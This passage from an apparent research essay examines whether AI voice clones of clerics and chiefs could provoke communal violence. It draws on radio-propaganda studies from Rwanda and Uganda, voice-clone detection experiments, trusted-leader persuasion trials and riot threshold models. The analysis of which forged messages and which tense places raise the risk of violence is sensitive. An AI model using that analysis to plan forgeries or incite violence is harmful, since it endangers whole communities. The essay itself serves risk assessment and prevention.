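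Yanagizawa-Drott gave Danning his data and code but does not appear to have published a reply. His 2014 paper answers part of the criticism. Field tests by other researchers found that the software predicts reception fairly accurately, and the errors were too small to explain the spillovers. However, these tests measured the signal, and he acknowledged that no data were available on who listened to RTLM.

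The most serious challenge to the figure of 51,000 comes from Nyseth Nzitatira, Billing and Edgerton (2024). In *How Radio Affects Violent Conflict*, they used new data on RTLM's coverage and what they consider more accurate measures of participation. They found no significant link between coverage and how many people took part, but violence was more likely to start immediately in areas with coverage. They suggest that the broadcasts helped to assemble the first group of killers. Straus had found no clear match between RTLM's range and where the killing began, but he did not know the range and had to test four guesses.

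A statistically insignificant result does not prove that the broadcasts led nobody to take part. But the estimate of 51,000 participants now depends on which data researchers use, so it is not settled. The claim that RTLM made the killing start sooner in some places has better support.

### Radio messages to the Lord's Resistance Army

Broadcasts can also reduce violence. The Lord's Resistance Army (LRA) is a rebel group from northern Uganda that filled its ranks by abducting children. After a military offensive in 2008, its fighters scattered in small groups across remote parts of the Democratic Republic of Congo, South Sudan and the Central African Republic. Radio stations in the region broadcast messages urging them to go home. Some messages explained how to surrender safely and promised an amnesty. In others, parents and former fighters spoke to people still with the group.

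Armand, Atwell and Gomes (2020), in *The Reach of Radio*, again used differences in reception caused by hills and valleys, but also followed the same places over time as stations joined the campaign. This design is stronger than a comparison at a single moment because it also accounts for lasting differences between places. They divided the region into 14-by-14-kilometre squares and estimated how many minutes of messages reached each one per day between 2008 and 2015. They found that the messages led more fighters to leave and reduced deaths, attacks on civilians and clashes with security forces.

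According to *Rebel radio* (2020), a summary by the American Economic Association, the messages prevented about 1,151 deaths and accounted for 297 of the 2,073 people who returned. In a 2018 draft, Armand and colleagues had estimated that the messages prevented between 2,222 and 2,586 deaths and led to 520 returns. The direction of the effect did not change, but the totals roughly halved, which shows how much such estimates depend on modelling choices.

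The draft also reports that a few minutes of broadcasting a day made almost no difference, while more than an hour a day reduced deaths by almost 15%. Looting increased, apparently because groups that had lost members needed supplies.

Unlike Yanagizawa-Drott, Armand and colleagues had some evidence that their audience was listening. In their survey of former LRA fighters, 73% had listened to the radio while with the group, and most of those had heard the messages. The survey left out fighters who never came home, and they may have heard less.

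Much of the campaign relied on voices that the fighters knew or could easily identify with. But the messages mixed family appeals with practical information, so it is hard to say whether a mother's voice persuaded fighters more than directions to a safe place to surrender. The amnesty was also real, and returning fighters could go on air to confirm it.

### Facebook and attacks on refugees

About a million refugees arrived in Germany in 2015 and 2016. In *Fanning the flames of hate*, Müller and Schwarz (2021) studied whether social media contributed to attacks on them. Their 2019 draft covers 3,335 incidents in 4,466 municipalities over 111 weeks. Two-thirds were cases of damage to refugee homes, including graffiti, and 534 were assaults. These attacks were serious, but none came close to mass violence.

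Müller and Schwarz counted the weekly posts about refugees on the Facebook page of Alternative for Germany (AfD), a right-wing party opposed to immigration. They estimated the share of residents in each municipality who used the page. In weeks with more such posts, attacks on refugees increased most where a larger share of residents used it. The same pattern appeared when they measured local Facebook use by the number of people who used the page of Nutella, a chocolate spread, so it did not simply reflect support for the AfD.

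Places where many people use Facebook may differ from others in other ways, so Müller and Schwarz also studied outages. During national Facebook outages, a rise in posts about refugees no longer went with a larger increase in attacks in areas with high Facebook use. The link also disappeared in municipalities where the internet had failed. Posts on other subjects, such as the European Union, did not predict attacks on refugees, and the link between refugee posts and attacks was weaker in weeks when big events like the Brexit vote dominated the news.

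The evidence from local outages is weaker than it sounds. The draft's summary statistics imply about 300 cases in which a municipality lost its internet in a given week. At the average rate of attacks, these would include only about two attacks in total, unless the outages mostly hit larger towns. The national outages affected many more people but occurred in only nine weeks. It is still fairly likely that social media spread hatred that led to some attacks, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

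Press reports were often less cautious than the research. The New Republic's *A new study links Facebook use to racial violence* repeated a finding that attacks rose by about 50% wherever Facebook use per person was one standard deviation above the national average. On its own, that figure does not show that Facebook caused the difference. Müller and Schwarz argued only that social media helps existing hatred to spread, not that it creates hatred from nothing.

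### From repeated messages to a single fake

All of these studies measured the effects of repeated messages, and none isolated the effect of impersonating someone. RTLM broadcast for about a year, its presenters and many of its guests spoke as themselves, and it had government support during the genocide. Its promise that killers would go unpunished was believable because officials and soldiers were also killing people, and a cloned voice alone would lack that backing.

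Repetition also seems to matter. The messages to the LRA had little effect when exposure was low, and RTLM's effect on militia violence rose sharply only when a large share of a village had reception. These results suggest that a single fake usually does less than a long campaign. But they are averages over many places, so they are weak evidence about the *tail risk*. Yanagizawa-Drott also used logarithms, which reduce the influence of the most violent villages. When he used plain numbers instead, his results depended more on whether he included the most violent 1%.

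The findings about timing are more relevant to a single fake. RTLM seems to have made violence start sooner in places it reached, and in Germany attacks rose in the same weeks as hostile posts. The Syrian recording of April 2025 also seems to have affected when and where violence began more than how far it went. If this is the usual pattern, a fake will be most dangerous where armed groups are ready to act and need only a trigger.

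The spillovers in Rwanda are consistent with this, since RTLM's influence apparently spread through militias that already existed. Phones can carry a message much further than the 10 kilometres that Yanagizawa-Drott found, but it is unclear whether they make violence more likely overall. Danning lists several studies that linked mobile coverage to more collective violence in Africa, and others that linked it to fewer attacks in Iraq and less violent unrest in Myanmar. He also cites research finding that Nazi radio encouraged people to denounce Jews in places with a history of antisemitism but had the opposite effect where antisemitism had been weak.

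The same methods would be hard to apply to a single fake. Suppose a cloned voice message reached 100 villages and missed 100 similar ones, and people died in three of the villages it reached and one of those it missed. The difference could easily be chance. Müller and Schwarz needed thousands of incidents to find their pattern, and most fakes lead to none. Private messages also travel through friends, relatives and political groups, so the people who receive a fake are not a random sample. Researchers would need something like a network failure that happened to cut off some places while the message was spreading.

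Cheap cloning could make this research more relevant because a forger could release new recordings every day. Such a campaign would be more like a radio station than the single letter in North Maluku, and it would last long enough for researchers to detect its effects from outages and gaps in coverage.

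## Experiments on belief in cloned voices and trust in leaders

Experiments can show whether a particular listener believed a message or cared who it came from, because the researchers choose who hears what. Statistical studies of broadcasts cannot, because they compare places. Some experiments have tested whether people can tell a cloned voice from a real one, and others have tested whether a recorded message from a trusted leader changes people's attitudes. For ethical reasons, researchers mostly measure judgements, attitudes and stated intentions.

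### Telling a clone from a real voice

In January 2024, a robocall imitating President Joe Biden's voice told Democratic voters in New Hampshire not to vote in the state's primary. A magician had made the recording for $150 with software from ElevenLabs. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) used the same company's software to clone the voices of 220 American speakers for *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*.

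Researchers played pairs of short clips to 304 people and asked whether the same person was speaking in both, without mentioning AI. Another 300 people heard one clip at a time and judged whether it was real or AI-generated. This second group correctly identified 61% of the clones and 67% of the real voices, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. They did better with longer clips and with unscripted speech. A false instruction can be short and scripted, which is the kind of clip they found hardest to judge.

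Tang and Groh (2026), in *VIPBench*, repeated the comparison of pairs on a larger scale, with 1,290 listeners, 100 American public figures and a different commercial cloning system. Listeners accepted the clones less often than in the earlier study, but they also accepted genuine recordings less often.

| Pair of clips | Heard as one person: Barrington and colleagues (median listener) | Heard as one person: Tang and Groh (all answers) |
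|---|---|---|
| Two real recordings of the same person | 100% | 69% |
| A real recording and a clone of the same person | 83% | 59% |
| Real recordings of two similar speakers | 11% | 26% |

The difference probably comes largely from the recordings. Barrington's speakers recorded all their clips for one project, while Tang and Groh took theirs from separate interviews and podcasts, where a person's microphone and mood may change. Listeners also failed to identify the public figure in 78% of Tang and Groh's trials, so most of the judgements are effectively about strangers.

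These results weaken the test Marwan Kiwan proposed when he asked Syrians to compare his voice with the recording. A viewer who heard a difference had some reason to believe him, but Tang and Groh's listeners also heard a difference between two genuine recordings of the same person about three times in ten.

Experts who compare voices for the courts estimate how strongly two recordings support the view that the same person is speaking, but this does not establish whether a human was speaking. *Same Speaker, Not Human* (2026), a study of two practising forensic examiners, explains that a clone can therefore count as a strong match. If Syrian investigators had matched Kiwan's voice to the recording, they would still have had to rule out AI before concluding that he had spoken.

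### Doubt about real recordings

Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, compared 40 human voices with 40 clones of them and 40 generic AI voices that imitated no particular person. When 50 British listeners heard all three kinds together, they judged 70% of the clones to be human, compared with 72% of the real voices and 39% of the generic ones. In an earlier experiment, listeners rated the clones as slightly more dominant than the real speakers (49 against 44 on a 100-point scale).

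The researchers removed breaths, clicks and background noise from every clip, including the real ones, which may have made the human speakers sound less human. A forger might not edit clips as carefully. Each voice spoke only one sentence.

Hearing cloned voices made listeners more likely to doubt real ones. People who heard the 40 real recordings alongside generic AI voices called 81% of the real recordings human. A separate group heard the same recordings alongside clones and called only 62% of them human.

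The same thing may be happening outside the laboratory. In *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, Müller and Choong (2026) ran an online game in which 1,768 people judged clips from 138 speech-generating systems and from real speakers. Players spotted 71% of the fakes, about the same as the 73% in a similar game from 2021, but recognised only 64% of the real recordings as real, down from 73%. Fakes from commercial services were the hardest to spot, with 61% detected.

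Müller and Choong conclude that people increasingly distrust authentic speech. That is plausible, though the players chose to take part and knew they were looking for fakes. The real clips in the newer game also came from different collections, which may explain part of the drop. If the trend is real, it strengthens the liar's dividend and would make a genuine denial sent as a voice message less convincing.

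In these studies, people usually detect fakes better than chance, but not by much. *The Voiceprint Fallacy* (2026) cites an analysis of 56 papers that put average accuracy for fake audio at 62%, though that figure came from only eight estimates. Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues (2026), in *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*, also found above-chance performance in a preregistered experiment. This level of accuracy is little help to a crowd deciding whether to act on a message, because if 60% of the people who hear a clone recognise it as fake, the other 40% may still include enough people to start a fight.

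### Followers who know the voice

A false instruction has to convince people who know the supposed speaker, but most of these experiments tested listeners who were strangers to the speaker. Lavan and colleagues point out that people remember the voices of friends and partners in far more detail, so a clone that fools a stranger may not fool someone who knows the speaker.

In *Perception and Social Evaluation of Cloned and Recorded Voices*, Rosi, Soopramanien and McGettigan (2025) cloned the voices of pairs of friends, then asked 47 of the friends and 47 strangers to rate the clones and the original recordings. The friends rated the clones as less trustworthy and competent than the originals, or about the same, while the strangers tended to prefer the clones. The experiment measured impressions rather than belief, and a friend who finds a clone slightly less trustworthy may still believe it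 is real.

An experiment by Barnekow and colleagues suggests that people can fail to recognise a cloned voice as fake even when they know the speaker. The researchers cloned a university professor's voice and played it to people who knew the professor. *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (Gohsen, Libera and colleagues, 2026) reports that these listeners recognised the clone as fake in only 37% of cases. They could also answer that they had no idea, so this figure is not directly comparable with the 50% expected from guessing between real and fake. Still, knowing the professor's voice did not protect them much. Followers may know a cleric about as well as students know a lecturer, from listening to him speak in public, but a village elder's neighbours would know him much better.

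In *Known-Voice Cloning and the Limits of Personality Transfer for Character Design* (2026), participants heard a virtual character speak in a clone of a voice they knew. They often recognised the speaker, as people can even when they are only modestly better than chance at detecting that a voice is synthetic. Yet they did not attribute the speaker's personality to the character. A virtual character is visibly someone else, however, while a voice message that seems to come from a chief gives listeners no such reason to separate the voice from the chief.

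### Other languages, accents and listening conditions

Almost all of this evidence comes from English. In 2023 Mai and colleagues tested English and Mandarin speakers, and fakes fooled both groups about 27% of the time, according to the science magazine Nautilus. But their experiment used only one speaker in each language, and the fakes were less advanced than today's. Gohsen and colleagues report that in another experiment, which also included German, listeners were 50% to 60% accurate, depending on their country and the language.

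Evidence on Arabic matters more for places like Syria, but there is little of it. *Tell me Habibi, is it Real or Fake?* (2025) tested 19 people, 15 of them native Arabic speakers, on videos in which people switched between Arabic and English. They judged 60% of the videos correctly. Most missed the fake when the altered word was English, perhaps because cloning software handles English better. If so, fakes made entirely in Arabic might be easier to spot, at least with the software of the time.

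Accent may be harder for forgers to reproduce than language. Zhou, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Voice “Cloning” is Style Transfer*, recorded 86 people in the United States whose first language was not English and cloned their voices with three widely used systems. The clones sounded more like native English speakers, and more like one another, than the originals did. The 177 listeners, all Americans who spoke only English, also rated the clones warmer, more authoritative and more trustworthy.

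This could affect the two kinds of faked message differently. A chief's neighbours might notice that his accent had become closer to that of a national newsreader. People from another community, who have never heard him, would not notice the change and might find the clone more commanding than his real voice. But Zhou and colleagues tested accents in English, and the same software may not flatten a regional accent in Arabic or Hausa in the same way.

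These experiments also do not reproduce the sound of a voice note that has passed through several phones. Poor sound might hide a clone's faults or make the supposed speaker harder to recognise. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026) came closest, with short scripts for scam phone calls. Its 22 participants judged only 37.5% of the clips correctly, but with so few people and only 16 clips, a result below 50% probably reflects guessing. The AI voices were also generic and did not imitate anyone. PsyPost's *AI voice clones are easier to understand in noisy environments* describes an experiment in which listeners understood clones better than real voices against background noise, so a cloned announcement might be easy to understand in a busy street.

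Attention is another difference. Barrington and colleagues suggest that people who are not concentrating on a voice will be easier to fool. In the one direct test of this, Gohsen and colleagues cloned the voices of four well-known newsreaders and gave 30 participants a simple memory task while they listened. The task did not generally make them worse at spotting fakes, and watching related news footage made them better. But the distraction was mild, and the participants were calm and knew that some voices were fake, whereas someone who receives a warning of an attack at night is frightened and may never think of AI.

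### Fake video, fake audio and fake text

Even an undetectable voice clone adds to the danger only if people would have doubted the same words in writing. Barari, Lucas and Munger tested this in *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media*, working with a professional actor and industry partners to make deepfake videos of invented political scandals. People found the videos about as credible as the same kind of false story in text or audio. More than 40% of a representative American sample believed the fakes, according to *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds*, from Lucas's university, WashU. The videos also made people think worse of the politician, but so did other fake news and ordinary attack advertisements.

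This finding fits the evidence from the North Maluku letter that false provocations gain little from cloning. But other researchers who tested three false news stories found video more credible than text or audio, so the question isn't settled. Experiments like Barari's also show each version to the same number of people. A clip of an apparent threat could do more harm than a written quotation if it spreads further, even if each viewer is no more likely to believe it. A voice message may also be the only version that works on people who cannot read.

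The experiment closest to a false provocation used a video by the news site BuzzFeed in which a fake Barack Obama insults Donald Trump. Some participants saw edited versions that hid the deception, and others saw the whole video, which explains the trick. According to Good Authority's *Deepfakes are here. These deceptive videos erode trust in all news media*, those who saw the edited versions were no more likely to believe that Obama had insulted Trump, but they were much more likely to be uncertain.

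That is reassuring in a calm country, but uncertainty may be enough to lead to violence where people already fear an attack. A man who thinks there is an even chance that a neighbouring cleric has called for his family's death may pick up a weapon. Viewers also know Obama's manner unusually well, and they tend to doubt a fake whose words do not fit the speaker's known positions. But the Syrian recording and the fake video of Suvendu Adhikari fitted what many people already thought of the two men.

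None of these experiments measured whether anger at a speaker spreads to the speaker's whole community, which is what makes a false provocation dangerous. Barari and colleagues asked what people thought of the politician in the fake, but a viewer can come to despise a politician without wanting to hurt his voters. In Ternate and Tidore, rioters who had read words attributed to one church leader attacked Christians in general. Researchers would have to measure attitudes toward the speaker's whole community to see how often this happens.

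### What a leader's word can change

The best experiment on trusted leaders took place in Maiduguri, in north-east Nigeria, where the militant group Boko Haram began. In *Trusted authorities can change minds and shift norms during conflict*, Blair, Littman and colleagues (2021) tested whether religious leaders could persuade people to accept former fighters back. *Reintegrating Boko Haram returnees* (Blair, 2022) reports that, at the start, about 90% of people supported torturing returnees and half supported executing them. Yet in interviews some residents said they would follow their leaders' guidance. One said, "If our leaders said to welcome them back, we would."

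*Improving Community Acceptance of Returnees from Boko Haram in Nigeria*, a summary by the research organisation Innovations for Poverty Action, describes an experiment with 1,452 people from 57 randomly selected communities and camps for displaced people. In 2018 the researchers randomly assigned participants to hear one of two recorded radio messages, either a religious leader speaking about the importance of forgiveness or a message about health and hygiene.

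Interviewers then asked about a hypothetical former fighter who wanted to return. IPA reports that 70% of those who had heard the religious leader were willing to accept the fighter, compared with 60% of the others. Blair and colleagues found that the message also raised people's estimates of how many others in their community supported reintegration, by 6 to 10 percentage points. This effect may matter as much as the first, because people who would not act alone may act when they expect their neighbours to do the same.

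A ten-point change from one recording is large, considering what Boko Haram had done to these communities. But the questions were about an imaginary person, and agreeing with an interviewer had no consequences for participants. Some may have guessed which answer the researchers hoped for.

The experiment also doesn't show how much the speaker mattered. The comparison message had a different subject as well as a different speaker, so the ten points combine the effect of the leader's authority with the effect of the argument for forgiveness. An unknown speaker making the same argument might have produced part of that effect. This matters for forgery because cloning a leader's voice helps a forger only if the same words would have less effect in a stranger's voice. The residents' remarks about following their leaders suggest that authority had some effect, but not how much.

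Other evidence suggests that trusted people can change behaviour as well as opinions. *Religious leaders can motivate men to cede power and reduce intimate partner violence* (2022) reports an experiment in Uganda, which could measure violence as an outcome because the leaders were trying to prevent it. The radio messages to the Lord's Resistance Army also reduced deaths, although they came with a real amnesty.

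All of these messages asked people to be less violent, and it is unclear whether a call to violence would have as much influence. Most people have strong inhibitions against killing, and an attack is far riskier than telling an interviewer that a former fighter may come home. But the Nigerian cleric was arguing against his listeners' fear and anger, whereas a forged warning of an attack would appeal to those emotions. A forged message also need not mention killing. People who hear their chief tell them to gather and guard the village may readily do so, and an armed gathering in a tense place can turn violent without further instruction.

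No experiment has yet combined belief in cloned voices with trust in leaders. Blair and colleagues used a real religious leader, so they did not test whether listeners could detect a fake. The tests of clones measured whether people could spot a fake, mostly using strangers' voices, but not whether they would do what the voice told them. In the Biden robocall, a known clone of his voice gave a false instruction to tens of thousands of voters in his own party, but the case does not show how many believed it or stayed at home because of it.

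Researchers could close much of this gap without putting anyone in danger. With a cleric's consent, they could clone his voice and have the clone give his congregation harmless advice, such as when to attend a vaccination clinic. Some members would hear the clone, some would hear the cleric himself, and some would hear a stranger reading the same words. Comparing responses to the cleric and the stranger would show how much influence his authority adds, and comparing responses to the cleric and the clone would show how much of that influence a forger could gain. The researchers would have to tell everyone about the clone afterwards, which might itself make the congregation less willing to trust the cleric's real recordings.

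## Models of crowds and the arithmetic of rare disasters

Experiments measure how one listener reacts to a message. But someone who believes a message may still stay home unless others go out first, so the size of a riot also depends on how people respond to one another. Sociologists and political scientists have modeled this process. Their models cannot predict a particular riot, but they help explain why two similar faked messages can have very different results.

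### One hundred people in a square

*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) gives each member of a crowd a threshold, the share of the crowd that must already be rioting before that person will join. Joining becomes safer as a riot grows, because the police are less likely to catch any one rioter. An instigator has a threshold of zero and will riot alone. A cautious person might wait until 80% or 90% of the crowd had joined.

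In Granovetter's example, 100 people in a square have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. A person's threshold is the number of others who must be rioting before that person will join. The person with a threshold of 0 breaks a window, the person with a threshold of 1 joins, then the person with a threshold of 2, and eventually all 100 are rioting. If someone with a threshold of 2 replaces the person with a threshold of 1, nobody joins the first rioter and the riot ends. Granovetter points out that newspapers would describe the first crowd as radicals and the second as solid citizens watching a troublemaker, although the two crowds differ by one person.

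The general rule is a single equation. If r(t) is the share of the crowd rioting at step t, and F(x) is the share of people whose threshold is x or lower, then:

r(t + 1) = F(r(t))

The riot stops growing when F(r) = r. Granovetter also applied this rule to a crowd whose thresholds followed a bell curve with an average of 25. As he increased the standard deviation, the final number of rioters rose slowly to about six, then jumped to nearly 100 at a standard deviation of about 12.2.

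A message that seems to come from a leader could lower many people's thresholds at once. Anger or a sense of duty makes joining seem more worthwhile, and joining seems safer to people who know their neighbours heard the same call, because they expect company. In Granovetter's equation, if thresholds average 25 with a standard deviation of 10, only about one person riots. If a message lowers everyone's threshold by three points, about three people riot, but if it lowers them by five, everyone eventually does. A slightly more persuasive fake could therefore do far more harm in one crowd and make no difference in another.

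Real crowds are less tidy than Granovetter's basic model, which assumes that everyone watches everyone else equally. When he and his colleagues gave friends more influence than strangers, the crowd with thresholds from 0 to 99 usually produced a single rioter instead of 100. Chance also affects who turns up. If crowds of 100 gather at random from a city with that same mix of thresholds, 37% will contain no instigator, and another 14% will have one instigator but nobody ready to be second. About half would produce one rioter or none. The same fake could start a riot one evening and do nothing the next, so a town that stayed calm after one fake is not necessarily safe from another.

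Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, questioned the assumption that people follow their thresholds exactly by letting simulated people occasionally join too early or hold back too long. With exact thresholds at Granovetter's tipping point, a quarter of their crowds of 100 ended in a nearly complete riot and the rest fizzled out. With a little randomness, all of them ended in a full riot. Randomness could also start a riot in a crowd with no instigator, because someone eventually acted before their threshold was met. Both effects were stronger in crowds of 1,000, while crowds of ten stayed unpredictable.

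If real crowds behave like this, a lack of instigators does little to prevent a riot in a large crowd that is already fairly willing, so a faked message that supplies an instigator adds little risk. A fake that makes many people more willing would add more. But neither model was fitted to data on real riots or explains where people's thresholds come from.

### Rumours, leaders and policing within groups

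Political scientists have also simulated how rumours survive inside ethnic groups. In a single group, rumours that promoted violence often died out. They could survive without a leader's help, but lasted best when leaders held extreme beliefs and talked often with their followers. With two rival groups, rumours stayed rare in both as long as the leaders of one group kept advocating moderation, but survived much more often when the leaders on each side tried to outdo each other.

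A voice clone could imitate an extreme leader, but one recording is a poor substitute for frequent contact, as the radio studies also suggest. The simulations suggest that a moderate leader protects his rivals' followers as well as his own if he keeps talking.

In 1996 the political scientists James Fearon and David Laitin asked why neighbouring ethnic groups fight so rarely. In their model, people know who is trustworthy in their own group but cannot tell members of the other group apart. Peace can last in two ways. In the first, each group threatens to punish the whole of the other group for any offence, and fear of a spiral of revenge deters people from offending. In the second, known as in-group policing, each group ignores offences by individual outsiders because it expects the other group to punish its own offenders.

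A fake provocation in a leader's name especially threatens in-group policing, because the leader is one of the people who are supposed to punish offenders. If he seems to be the offender, the other group has less reason to wait for justice. In Jaramana, the Druze religious authority condemned any insult to the Prophet, as in-group policing requires, but only after gunmen had attacked the town.

In-group policing can prevent killing, but leaders can also use it to organise killing, a "dark side" that Bhavnani and Backer (1999) studied in *Localized Ethnic Conflict and Genocide* using data from Rwanda and Burundi. A false instruction could also turn in-group policing to this use, because people who believe that their leader has ordered an attack may fear punishment if they refuse. A forger can fake the order, but someone on the spot has to make the threat of punishment believable.

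### Do rumours start riots, or do organisers?

Horowitz and Paul Brass, a political scientist who studied northern India for decades, disagree about what happens before a riot. Horowitz gives rumour a central role because he found that rumours of aggression by the target group almost always circulate first. USIP reports that these rumours often describe exactly what the crowd is about to do. Horowitz also argued that riots tend not to arise from private quarrels, and that rioters treat the actions of a few people as those of a whole group. This suggests a forged insult will be more dangerous in a leader's name than in a neighbour's, although the crowds in Bangladesh did not need a leader's name.

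Rumours may play a part in fewer riots than Horowitz suggests. CityLab cites a 1960s US government report that found rumours had helped to incite 65% of the race riots of the civil rights era, though that figure and Horowitz's claim may cover different kinds of rumour.

In *On the Study of Riots, Pogroms, and Genocide*, Brass (2002) compares riots in places where they keep recurring to a staged drama, with phases of rehearsal, enactment and interpretation. In what he calls "institutionalized riot systems", "fire tenders" keep tension alive between riots, and "conversion specialists" address the mob and signal when the violence should start. Afterwards, politicians and newspapers attribute the killing to an angry public, which protects the organisers. Organisers often stage riots around elections to unite their own community behind them. In a passage quoted in *Brass on anti-Muslim violence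 in India* (2020), he argues that such people have a form of control over the "incidence and timing of riots".

Brass based this account mainly on the city of Aligarh. *Politics by other means*, Hansen's (2006) review of Brass's book, reports that riots there recurred over several decades in only four or five localities. Each had experienced riot specialists who could turn rumours into local mobilisation. A larger study, *The Political Logic of Ethnic Violence* (Dhattiwala and Biggs 2012), also supports a political explanation. It compared 216 towns and rural areas in the Indian state of Gujarat, where violence killed at least 1,000 Muslims in 2002. Killing was most likely where the Hindu nationalist BJP faced the closest electoral competition, less likely where the party was weak, and least likely where it was strong.

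This is good evidence that politics influenced where people died, but it does not show that organisers controlled the crowds. Politicians in a close race might hold back the police, which would lower the risk to rioters and fit Horowitz's account equally well. Hansen also asks why riots happen in places that have no riot system. He suggests that the theory comes close to a tautology if the answer is that a first riot is an early step in building one. A. R. Momin, a sociologist who reviewed the same book, objected to generalising from one unusual city and pointed out that alert officials and local leaders had thwarted riot specialists in Bhiwandi in 1992 and Surat in 2002. Studies that look only at places with riots also cannot show whether peaceful towns have similar networks.

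Cheap cloning would matter more if Horowitz is right. A message from a cloned leader could make a rumour more convincing, and people who would have ignored an anonymous story might gather. But if rumours precede almost every riot, tense places rarely lack them, so cloning would have to make rumours more convincing rather than just add more of them to raise the risk.

If Brass is right, organisers choose when a riot will happen and then look for an excuse. Voice cloning would save them some effort, but the number of riots would still depend on elections and the police. Organisers might find cloning more useful after a riot, when they could blame an unknown forger for violence they had planned. Brass's account is more convincing for Bugesera, where soldiers and militiamen took part, and Horowitz's is more convincing for Jaramana, where the recording set off protests at once.

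### What ten times more fakes would do

The effect of cheap cloning depends on several quantities that nobody has measured. A calculation with invented numbers shows how they combine:

outbreaks per year = fakes × share reaching a tense place × share believed × share left unrestrained

Suppose that forgers produce 2,000 fakes a year in the names of community authorities. One in 20 reaches a place where two groups are already close to violence, which leaves 100. One in ten of those is believed by enough people that a crowd gathers in the street, which leaves ten. Police, neighbours or the leader stop all but one in 20 of these gatherings from turning deadly. The result is, on average, one deadly outbreak every two years.

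The table shows what could happen if fakes became ten times more common. All of its numbers are invented.

| What changes | Calculation | Outbreaks per year |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (starting point) | 2,000 × 5% × 10% × 5% | 0.5 |
| Ten times more fakes | 20,000 × 5% × 10% × 5% | 5 |
| Ten times more, but people believe only 2% | 20,000 × 5% × 2% × 5% | 1 |
| Ten times more, but only five towns lack restraint | 5 × (1 − 0.9¹⁰) | 3.3 |
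| Only cloned fakes increase, from 200 to 2,000 | 3,800 × 5% × 10% × 5% | 0.95 |
| Organisers would have caused four-fifths of the original outbreaks anyway | 0.4 + (0.1 × 10) | 1.4 |
| Ten times more, and restraint fails twice as often | 20,000 × 5% × 10% × 10% | 10 |

Ten times as many fakes lead to ten times as many outbreaks only if the other shares stay the same. That is most plausible where forgers previously lacked something that cloning now provides. For example, a convincing false instruction used to be very hard to make in a community whose armed men will act only on their chief's word and whose language few outsiders speak.

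Fakes may become less believable as they become more common. In economists' models of rumours before uprisings, people discount a rumour more heavily the further it is from what they already know, so very extreme rumours have little effect. Listeners in recent experiments have also become more suspicious of recordings in general. But frightened people may react differently from calm listeners. Surveys in insurgency-affected areas of Thailand and the Philippines found that people's worldview, sense of threat and earlier exposure to rumours influenced whether they believed new ones, while education and income did not. Repeated fakes could therefore make frightened people more receptive instead of more sceptical.

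The number of places at risk may limit the number of outbreaks. In the table's fourth row, five towns have nobody able to restrain a crowd, and each initially receives one fake a year. If each town receives ten fakes a year, there is a 65% chance that people in a given town will believe at least one. At 100 a year, this is almost certain, but if each town has at most one outbreak a year, the total cannot exceed five.

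Riots do seem to be concentrated in this way. *Is Ethnic Violence Self-Perpetuating?* (2025) notes that they tend to recur in the same places, either because one riot makes another more likely or because the same local conditions cause them all. If local conditions explain the pattern, the limit will hold until those conditions change. If riots cause further riots, an outbreak that started with a fake could add a town to the places where riots recur.

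Forgery also cost almost nothing before voice cloning, as the Ternate pamphlet shows. If only one fake in ten uses cloning, making ten times as many cloned fakes will not quite double the total number of fakes. If forgers switch from written fakes to cloned ones, the total will not rise, and cloning will matter only if people find a voice more convincing. With the starting numbers, raising the share of fakes that people believe from 10% to 15% would mean one outbreak every 16 months instead of every two years.

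Brass's account implies another limit. If organisers would have found a pretext for four in five of the original outbreaks, those 0.4 outbreaks a year depend on the organisers' plans, and more fakes would not multiply them. Only the remaining 0.1 would grow tenfold, taking the total to 1.4 a year.

The increase could also be more than tenfold. A mediator who can check one frightening message in an evening may not have time for ten. Once people know about cloning, they may also disbelieve a genuine call for calm. If restraint failed in one case in ten instead of one in 20, ten times as many fakes would cause 20 times as many outbreaks.

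The calculation treats the steps as independent, but the same places probably fail at several of them. A town with partisan police is also likely to have frightened residents who will believe a warning, and forgers have reason to target it. Multiplying average shares would then understate the number of outbreaks. But each extra fake may go to a place where violence is less likely than in the last, and then an estimate of a tenfold increase would be too high.

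### Frequency and size

The *tail risk* depends on how deadly outbreaks become as well as on how often they begin. Suppose that, of every 100 outbreaks, 90 kill two people each, nine kill 20 each and one kills 2,000. The largest outbreak then accounts for 85% of the 2,360 deaths. These numbers are also invented, but they show why the average is a poor guide. Someone who studied ten outbreaks would probably see only small ones and conclude that such violence kills a handful of people at a time.

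With this distribution, half an outbreak a year leads to an average of one case of mass violence every 200 years, and five a year lead to one every 20 years. But the extra outbreaks may be less dangerous, because the most volatile places would probably have had outbreaks anyway. If only one in 500 of the extra outbreaks became mass violence, there would be one case about every 70 years, so ten times as many outbreaks would lead to about three times as many disasters.

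Cloning might also affect size directly, but this is harder to support, and the Syrian case gives little sign of it. A large riot often consists of many small ones. Granovetter cites research that counted more than 1,850 separate riot actions over five days of the 1965 Watts riot in Los Angeles. Fakes released after the first killing could help spread violence between neighbourhoods, but real deaths already give people a reason to fight. Granovetter's work on this question was inconclusive. Some movement between crowds spreads a riot, but too much can leave a crowd without the people who keep it going.

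Severe outbreaks are rare compared with the number of places where they could happen. Fearon and Laitin estimated that in any year only about five in 10,000 pairs of neighbouring ethnic groups in Africa had a recorded violent conflict. Their data are decades old and must miss many small clashes, but even ten times as many conflicts would have left more than 99% of pairs at peace in a given year. The Early Warning Project, run by the US Holocaust Memorial Museum and Dartmouth College, has historically found only one or two new mass killings a year worldwide, though it counts only those of at least 1,000 civilians, a much higher threshold than the 100 deaths that define mass violence here.

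Such low rates make a change difficult to detect. Suppose 1.5 mass killings begin in an average year and faked messages raise the rate by a tenth. That would add about one mass killing every seven years, too few to distinguish from chance. The harm would still be very large, since each of these events kills at least 1,000 people.

### Early forecasts and the record to 2026

In 2018 two American law professors, Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron, warned that deepfakes could incite violence where tension was already high. They imagined, for example, a fake video of an American general burning a Quran in Afghanistan. They expected the tools to become available to almost anyone with a laptop, as they have. They also coined the term "liar's dividend" for the advantage liars gain when they can dismiss real recordings as fake, and cases like that of India's national security adviser have since supported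 their warning.

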